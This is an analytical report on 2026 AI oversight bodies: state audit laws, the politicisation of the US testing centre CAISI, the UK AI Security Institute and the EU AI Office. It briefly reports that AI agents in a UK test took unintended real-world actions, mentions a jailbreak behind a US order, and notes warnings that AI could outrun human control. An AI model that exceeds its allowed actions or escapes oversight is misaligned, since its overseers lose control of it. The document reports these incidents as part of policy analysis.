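On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. California and New York already had AI safety laws, but neither state's law requires an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. From 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has complied with the Act's safety and transparency rules and with its own framework. The auditor does not have to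 judge whether a model is safe, so a company could write a weak framework, follow it and pass the audit.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, much like the upfront fee arrangement that rating agencies accepted in 2008. But no state office accredits auditors or can disqualify them, nobody has to repeat their work, and a developer can keep the same firm indefinitely. Gujarat's old system didn't have readings repeated either, but it at least certified auditors and limited how long a firm could audit the same plant.

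Illinois does better on public disclosure. The developer must publish the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it, though it may redact trade secrets and security details. The report must describe any material departures from the rules and explain the audit's methods, which would help outsiders notice a superficial audit. The law also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report violations. However, the developer can forbid auditors to take notes or copy documents, and it sends the state a redacted copy of the report. A version of the bill that preceded the final Act set the penalty for skipping an audit at up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. Even the higher amount is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

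Connecticut's governor signed the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) in May 2026. Under the Act, the state's Department of Consumer Protection will approve up to five independent verification organisations to check whether AI models meet standards for preventing harm. The pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030. Participation is voluntary for developers, which presumably lets them choose their verifier. The Act does not specify who pays.

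An organisation applying to be a verifier in Connecticut proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own way of measuring it, and the department decides whether to accept them. This suits a field without settled standards, but it could let developers choose the verifier with the easiest test unless the department holds all five organisations to a similar standard. A developer that passes may use the result as evidence if someone sues over an injury or property damage, but only for the kinds of harm the verifier checked. It cannot use the result against the state's attorney general.

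Virginia has not set up a verification scheme. In February 2026 a House committee backed a version of Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) that would have given the state's technology agency a licensing role. Two days later a Senate committee rewrote a parallel bill to order only a study. The law that passed, Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), took the Senate's approach and directed a legislative commission to report by 1 November on whether a licensing scheme was feasible.

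A fourth proposal would create a single national body. In July, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a "Frontier AI Standards Body" modelled on FINRA, the private non-profit that regulates US securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes the plan, under which developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, and later required to sell the model in the United States. Also in July, the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

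| Scheme | Who accredits | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's experimental system | Pollution board | Researchers, at random | Common pool | Pollution board |
| Illinois | Nobody | The developer | The developer | Nobody |
| Connecticut's pilot | Department of Consumer Protection | Probably the developer | Not specified | The department's commissioner |
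| Virginia | Nobody yet | Undecided | Undecided | Nobody yet |
| FINRA-style body | Probably Congress or a federal agency | Nobody, since there would be one body | Industry | Undecided, but a federal agency could direct or veto its actions |

### The case for putting verification outside government

After the *Slaughter* ruling, Congress can probably no longer protect the heads of a federal AI regulator from dismissal. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2026) contends that private auditors could provide some of the insulation from political pressure that independent commissions used to. A president can direct an agency's work every day, but politicians would deal with an auditor only occasionally, when its contract or licence came up for review. Long contracts and a formal procedure for ending them would make retaliation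 slower and more visible.

Wilf-Townsend's main example is an order from June 2026. Three days after the AI developer Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the commerce secretary told the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, which in practice meant withdrawing the models completely. According to Anthropic, the order did not explain the security concern in detail. The public had only the government's account, which relied on undisclosed evidence, and the company's, which was self-interested. An independent tester that had already examined the models could have given a third account, although it could not have cancelled the order.

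In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Andrew Freedman proposes separating measurement from political decisions. Accredited verifiers would test models against standards set by Congress or federal rule-makers and report to CAISI, and elected officials would decide how much risk to accept. Because several verifiers would publish comparable findings, an administration could not hide an inconvenient result by ignoring it. Freedman leads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such schemes, and he presents them as further along than they are. He counts Virginia among the states that have established independent verification, though its law only ordered a study. He also notes that the draft Great American AI Act names these verification organisations.

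Both arguments are plausible when the danger is a government suppressing findings. Argentina's government, for example, could not control the price index that PriceStats calculated in the United States. But an AI verifier, unlike a price researcher, needs the developer's permission or a legal right of access.

### Developers' money and governments' approval

Freedman expects competition to reward the verifiers best at finding risks. In Gujarat, competition had the opposite effect, because the factories were the customers and wanted a cheap, favourable report. Verifiers would compete on accuracy only if whoever chose them wanted accuracy. An insurer facing large claims might want it, and so might a public office that repeated the verifiers' tests.

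AI auditors could depend on their clients even more than Gujarat's did. The 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year had hundreds of plants to work for, while only a handful of companies are likely to meet Illinois's thresholds. An auditor that lost one of these companies as a client might lose much of its income, and its staff might hope for jobs at another. But having only a few large clients would also make public funding fairly cheap to organise. A state could charge every developer a compulsory fee, assign the auditors itself and send a second team to repeat one or two audits a year. Illinois already plans to charge developers for the cost of running its Act, so it has a way to collect the money.

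Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the costs of a national body differently. Neutral sources would fund the writing of safety standards, while developers would pay for shared testing equipment. Each developer would also commit to several years of funding and model access in one agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. They warn that a board with a majority of public members, like FINRA's, may not be enough, because those members' interests can change.

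Accreditation brings back political control. Freedman says a verifier that loses its independence should lose its accreditation, but someone has to decide when that has happened. If CAISI decides, the decision rests with officials who answer to the commerce secretary. In Connecticut, the commissioner of consumer protection may revoke a verifier's approval if its methods are ineffective, if it breaks its agreement with the department, or if its continued participation "would not be in the public interest". The last ground is broad enough for a commissioner to remove a verifier just for an embarrassing report. A government could also let the scheme expire in 2030 or leave it without money, since the department has to run it within its existing budget.

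Illinois avoids this danger by having no accreditation, but this leaves it no way to remove a bad auditor. It would be better to keep the power to revoke approval and restrict how officials use it. Officials could be required to give specific reasons, publish the evidence and let the verifier continue working until a court has heard its appeal. Approval by several states would add some protection, because a verifier removed by one state could continue under another's approval. Connecticut's law calls for the department to consider such arrangements in its evaluation of the pilot, due by the end of 2028.

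### The constitutional objection

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market group, argues that Congress cannot create a version of FINRA for AI because FINRA itself is unconstitutional. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) explains the group's reasoning. The Constitution's Appointments Clause controls how people acquire significant federal power, usually through nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA writes rules for brokers and punishes those who break them, but its officials are not appointed that way. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

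A brief is only one side's argument, and FINRA still operates, but courts have taken related objections seriously. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the firm was likely to win its claim that a private body cannot hold such power unsupervised. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Supreme Court treated the PCAOB as part of the government even though Congress had called it a private corporation, so calling an AI regulator private would not protect it from legal challenges.

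The objection is much weaker against bodies that only measure and report. Freedman's verifiers would leave fines and bans to the government, and the Appointments Clause does not govern auditors hired under state law. Hassabis's body could probably operate lawfully as long as participation was voluntary. Once companies needed its approval to release a model, it would have the power of a licensing authority, and courts would probably require that a federal agency be able to review and overrule its decisions. The president could then control those decisions through the agency.

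### Federal attempts to override state laws

The budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB also contained a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on AI. The House passed the bill in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. If a similar ban had been in force in 2026, Illinois could have passed its Act but could not have enforced the audits. Connecticut's verifiers could probably have kept working as private businesses, since developers join the pilot by choice, but the legal value of the state's approval would have been in doubt.

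President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws, and asked officials to draft a federal law overriding them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the audit duty stands unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. The order singled out laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that might violate their free speech rights. Illinois's requirement that companies publish audit reports could face that challenge, although courts often let governments require factual disclosures from businesses.

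Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the Act, but only if the state has designated that rule as a substitute. To qualify, the rule must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's, so a voluntary federal testing programme would not be enough. But this clause cannot bind Congress, which could cancel the audits without replacing them. Developers do not have to hire auditors until January 2028. If Congress acts before then, voters will have no audit reports under the Act from which to judge what they would lose.

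## The US government's AI testing centre

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, is already operating, unlike the state audit schemes. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, under voluntary agreements with their developers.

### From safety institute to standards centre

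The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, at President Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Congress passed no law establishing it, so a later administration could change its name, mission or leadership without asking Congress. In 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and published test results for a model from each company jointly with its UK counterpart.

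In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre kept testing models, though many people had expected it to give up safety work and promote AI instead. It published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. The first renaming therefore did less damage than Lutnick's statement suggested.

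The White House supported giving CAISI a legal basis. According to the news site MeriTalk, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January 2026 that such a law was an important part of the administration's AI plans, but he wanted the centre to focus on technical standards.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Transformer, which covers AI policy, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a supporter of AI safety work. Burns would have been testing his former employer and its competitors, which was a reasonable cause for hesitation, but the department knew where he had worked when it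 chose him.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and was well qualified. In early May he announced more testing agreements with developers. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website describing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The department gave no reason, so the deletion could have been anything from a routine edit to an attempt to play down the testing.

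Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

### The June order and the halt in publication

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme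 is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises a licensing requirement.

The order does not mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security in charge, and requires them only to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. A May draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultation, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft also allowed the government 90 days with each model.

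A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

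The halt was only partial. In July, NIST posted a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The two institutes found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. However, CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna raised this in an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), noting that CAISI had been assigned to study the subject under Trump's own 2025 AI plan.

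### Closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump signed another order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and the administration began calling AI "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in less than three years. Trump also put four officials in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

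Two weeks later the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal. If the official is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage CAISI when he and others told it to stop publishing.

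The Associated Press gave a fuller account on 8 November, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former government officials said CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. In September Trump had asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, a job for which CAISI would be an obvious choice.

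### Which capacities CAISI has lost

These events affected all five of the capacities that Freeman and Jacobs identify, but not equally.

| Capacity | What weakened it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Burns's removal, Fall's resignation and no permanent director by November | An acting director who also runs NIST |
| Staff | Departures, and the planned transfer of three senior officials | Enough people to keep testing models |
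| Money | The same $10 million a year from Congress for three years while the work grew | A temporary loan |
| Expertise | The NSA's new role, and little influence over decisions on particular models | Some of the government's best AI specialists, at least in mid-2026 |
| Reputation | The deleted web page and the halt in reports | Support from both parties in Congress and from OpenAI |

The clearest damage is to CAISI's leadership and reputation. Staff losses are harder to judge because the Associated Press mentions departures without giving a number. In mid-2026 Transformer still described CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions. But decision-makers seem to have given them little attention.

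CAISI was short of money well before 2026. It received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, as it had in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer says the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer's budget ratio is lower because it also counts half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is receiving over two years. Both comparisons imply that the UK institute's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

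According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the UK institute found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, but the public has little evidence of what it contributes.

### Secrecy, coordination and influence

There are three plausible explanations for these changes besides political capture.

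Security is a reasonable explanation for withholding some findings. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computer networks could help attackers, and the NSA knows far more than NIST about protecting secrets. But security doesn't explain withholding tests of whether a Chinese model repeats Communist Party propaganda, which are hardly dangerous to publish. CAISI also showed with its Kimi K3 assessment that it could publish something about cyber abilities, although attackers learned little from that report because anyone could download the model. The instruction to stop publishing was supposed to last while the government implemented the June order, whose 60-day deadline passed on 1 August. Three months later, the Associated Press found that CAISI was still not publishing.

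If security were the main reason for withholding reports, CAISI should be able to publish its methods, brief summaries and less sensitive results, with the same rules for every developer. Members of Congress with security clearances could check this by reading the withheld reports to see whether they were mainly dangerous to publish or just embarrassing, and whether officials had withheld bad results for some companies but released them for others.

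A White House official told The Information that the reason for moving CAISI's leaders was better coordination. Problems with the Commerce Department, the official said, had shown that they needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. The explanation has some merit, since Transformer found that CAISI had only a marginal role when the administration restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June. But coordination only requires CAISI to share its results with the White House, not to let the White House decide which results the public may see. A written agreement that let CAISI's scientists keep control of their findings would support the official's explanation, but the informal arrangement that the Associated Press describes gives outsiders nothing to check.

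Some people also think CAISI could gain influence and money from being near the president. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", which suggests he was not trying to shut it down. It would support this view if the administration asked Congress for a much larger budget, hired more specialists and acted on CAISI's findings even when it disliked them. In November, CAISI's regular funding was still $10 million.

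The White House clearly has more control over CAISI than it did in 2025, whatever its motive. No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a test result, and in that respect CAISI resembles Brazil's space institute more than Argentina's statistics office. But CAISI has mostly stopped publishing, while Brazil's institute continued. The case for political capture would be much stronger if internal records showed that officials blocked a report because it embarrassed the president or a friendly company.

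### The government's actions against Anthropic

A government can also use oversight to punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic has had reason to worry about this. Gizmodo recounts that in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic had objected to two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, and that Anthropic might disable or alter its software during an operation.

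These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons for the designation, which also pressured other defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

The first court rulings, both preliminary, differed. In March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under a different law while it considered the case. The appeals court gave more weight to the military's control over its AI suppliers during a conflict than to one company's financial losses.

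The Commerce Department issued its order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, ten days after Trump's executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The department used its power over exports instead. Anthropic withdrew both models completely because it could not tell in real time which users were foreign nationals. It restored Mythos 5 to selected partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after private negotiations. Five Democratic senators described these events in an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

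According to the senators, officials later described the security concern behind the order as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The senators accepted that the concern might be real but asked what standard the government had applied, who had made the decision and how a company could appeal.

It is unclear whether the government singled Anthropic out. The earlier dispute and Burns's removal suggest hostility. But OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 that month after talks with the administration, and Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access to Anthropic's models. Still, GPT-5.6 was a new model, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw two models that people were already using.

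CAISI could have helped settle this question. It had apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the order, and Fall had briefings on its capabilities, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the decision. If CAISI had published a short comparison, outsiders could have seen whether the same jailbreak worked on rival models. The results would have strengthened the government's case if Anthropic's safeguards were unusually weak, and Anthropic's case if they were not. The halt in publication therefore removed a protection for developers as well as for the public.

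### Letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president, raised the first objection from Congress. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but argued that public evaluations help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

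Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked for the specific reasons for the changes of director, the deleted agreements and the halt in publication, with answers due by 1 September. His letter treats Fall's departure as another removal by the White House, but the Commerce Department says Fall resigned from a temporary post.

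OpenAI also asked the government to strengthen CAISI, so the pressure to weaken it did not come from the whole industry. None of this had restored regular publication by November. Members of Congress can write to a department to ask for its reasons, but the department does not have to change its policy in response.

### The bills to give CAISI a legal basis

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, leads the three main proposals in Congress that affect CAISI. The narrowest is the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which he introduced on 18 June with co-sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*.

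The Great American AI Act is much broader. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it as a draft for comment on 4 June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They have since introduced parts of it as separate bills rather than introducing it whole. One is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July, which would regulate the largest developers.

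| Proposal | Status | Who chooses the head | Funding for CAISI | Publication of CAISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Approved by committee in June | Commerce secretary | $20 million a year authorised | Optional |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Commerce secretary | $100 million a year authorised, plus fees | No clear duty, though CAISI would have to summarise outside audits |
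| FRONTIER Act | Referred to committee in July | Commerce secretary appoints a separate under secretary | Not its main subject | Not its main subject |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would protect CAISI's existence better than its independence. The House Science Committee's version of the bill, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre within NIST and appoint a director within three months of the law taking effect. The director would take part in White House discussions on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The secretary would have to report to Congress each year on CAISI's budget, goals and staff shortages.

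But the director would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. Under the *Slaughter* ruling, Congress may still be able to protect the head of a body that only tests and reports, but the sponsors have not tried to do so. The director would not need Senate confirmation either, although that requirement helped to stop an unsuitable nominee at the labour statistics bureau. The text would not prevent another removal like Burns's, or require the secretary to replace a later director promptly.

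The bill also lets the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". This helps slightly, because it gives the choice to the director rather than the White House, but a director the secretary can dismiss at any time is unlikely to publish against the administration's wishes. CAISI would also need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had supplied, which could make it hard to explain a critical finding. The whole section would expire after five years.

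Even the bill's $20 million a year would be only a ceiling, since Congress decides actual spending separately. Obernolte proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and said nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer blames a House rule that limits how much new bills can authorise.

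The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would do more for CAISI's finances. CAISI could charge large developers and private auditors to recover its costs, and spend the money without waiting for Congress. CAISI would also license independent verification organisations, review their reports and publish periodic summaries of their findings. But the commerce secretary would still appoint the director without a fixed term, and the law establishing CAISI would expire after three years.

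As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead have a new under secretary for AI security license the verification organisations. The under secretary could also raise the thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, but the text gives no matching power to lower them. The Act would require the under secretary to keep covering developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, but a friendly official could interpret that requirement narrowly.

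The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This standard is clearer than the one the government gave Anthropic in June. A narrow jailbreak might not meet it, though an official who wanted to act against a company could still exaggerate the danger.

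Both broader proposals would override some state AI laws, probably including Illinois's audit requirement. States would lose audits that the president does not control, and the federal replacement would depend on officials whom the president can influence or dismiss. That would be a poor exchange unless the federal law also protected the testers and required them to publish.

None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, had pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on keeping models contained, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Unfinished bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

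## The UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office

No law established the UK's AI Security Institute either, yet it kept publishing in 2026 while CAISI mostly stopped. It also has far more money and staff than CAISI, but it is part of a government department. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, enforces a detailed law and can fine developers, but it is part of the European Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry.

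### From "safety" to "security"

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the UK institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI because developers' own safety research followed no common standard. It also said only governments could run some national security tests, which depend on very sensitive knowledge.

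At a conference in Munich on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, reposted as ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The institute's remit no longer included bias or freedom of speech, and it gave more weight to crime. A written statement to Parliament, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), followed ten days later.

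Critics saw a retreat. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* linked the new name to the UK's refusal that week, at a summit in Paris, to sign a declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, objected to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It warned that advanced models could themselves threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

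The change looks more like an ordinary shift in priorities than erosion. A new government may reasonably decide that a small testing body should work on weapons and cyberattacks first, and the institute kept its specialists and its access to models. It also kept working on the risk of losing control of AI, which was the subject of its starkest public warning in November 2026. But dropping the bias work left a gap, because the UK's data protection and equality regulators still deal with discrimination but do not have the institute's access to unreleased models.

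### What ministers can change without Parliament

The institute still had no statutory basis in early December 2026. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of advanced AI and that the institute is not a regulator. The ten gaps it lists include the lack of any statutory power to access a model or halt its release.

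In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards. Neither step gives the institute a legal footing. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), which sets out Burnham's plans, also mentions £500 million from the latest Budget, but that money covers AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

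On a single day in his first week in office, 22 July, Burnham broke up the technology department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that experts were divided over the wider reshuffle. Parliament examined the changes only afterwards. In August, Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that ministers had still not confirmed where the department's teams had gone (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). Her committee heard from witnesses on 15 September (Science and Technology Committee, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026).

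Being close to the prime minister may help the institute, since its warnings now reach him directly. But the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also makes that department responsible for AI strategy and for spreading the use of AI across the civil service. The officials who test AI therefore work in the same department as those who promote its adoption. The US plan to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the White House raised a similar worry. The British move was at least formal, and the government published it the same day.

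A minister could also narrow the institute's remit again, cut its share of the department's budget, or tell it to stop publishing, all without a vote in Parliament. Parliament approves each department's overall spending, but no law fixes how much of it the institute gets.

Staffing is better protected. The institute's employees are civil servants, and a 2010 law requires departments to recruit civil servants on merit through fair and open competition, with some exceptions, which makes it harder for a minister to install a loyalist. The leadership has still changed. In early 2026 the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. By November the institute had two directors, Nate Burnikell and Henry de Zoete. De Zoete had been an AI adviser to Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who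 founded the institute, and was now working under a Labour government.

### Access to models

The UK's AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra, which came out the same week.

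*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. Two weeks later, it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). That week, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

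The US government had a defensible reason. It wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners and was weighing AI's cyber risks after a series of incidents, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the rule applied "because they're American companies" and covered every new frontier model. If so, US testers presumably finished testing Astra before British testers began.

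By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's access had therefore depended on two decisions made in Washington.

The companies were following a request from their own government, not the institute's, so this pressure was neither industry capture nor political capture. A British law would help only partly. Parliament could require developers to submit any model they sell in the UK, but a developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments could delay its British release. The MPs' committee acknowledges that firms based in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

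### What the institute published in 2026

In May the institute published tests measuring the length of cyber tasks that AI models could reliably complete. That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were mostly well above the trend. In July the institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

The institute also had to report a failure of its own. In a test that deliberately allowed internet access, AI agents took real-world actions that the testers had not intended. Narayan told Parliament on 7 September that the institute had stopped all related work, investigated and published the results (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). A body under tight political control might have kept the incident quiet, although OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar incidents, so silence would have looked bad.

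Then, on 30 November, it released *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The web page still placed the institute in the department that Burnham had broken up in July. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs that day, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. The directors believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

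The letter is weak evidence of independence, because Burnham asked the institute to publish it. He wants an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and an alarming letter from his own experts helps him make the case. It would be stronger evidence if the institute published a finding he disliked, for example that an AI system the civil service had just adopted was unsafe. No such finding is on the public record, either because there hasn't been one or because the institute told ministers privately.

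### Who can instruct the AI Office

The European Commission set up the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, and the EU's AI Act became law that August. The Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, so every power the Act gives the office legally belongs to the Commission. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. Its head reports to the department's director-general, who reports to the commissioner for technology. Both can set the office's priorities.

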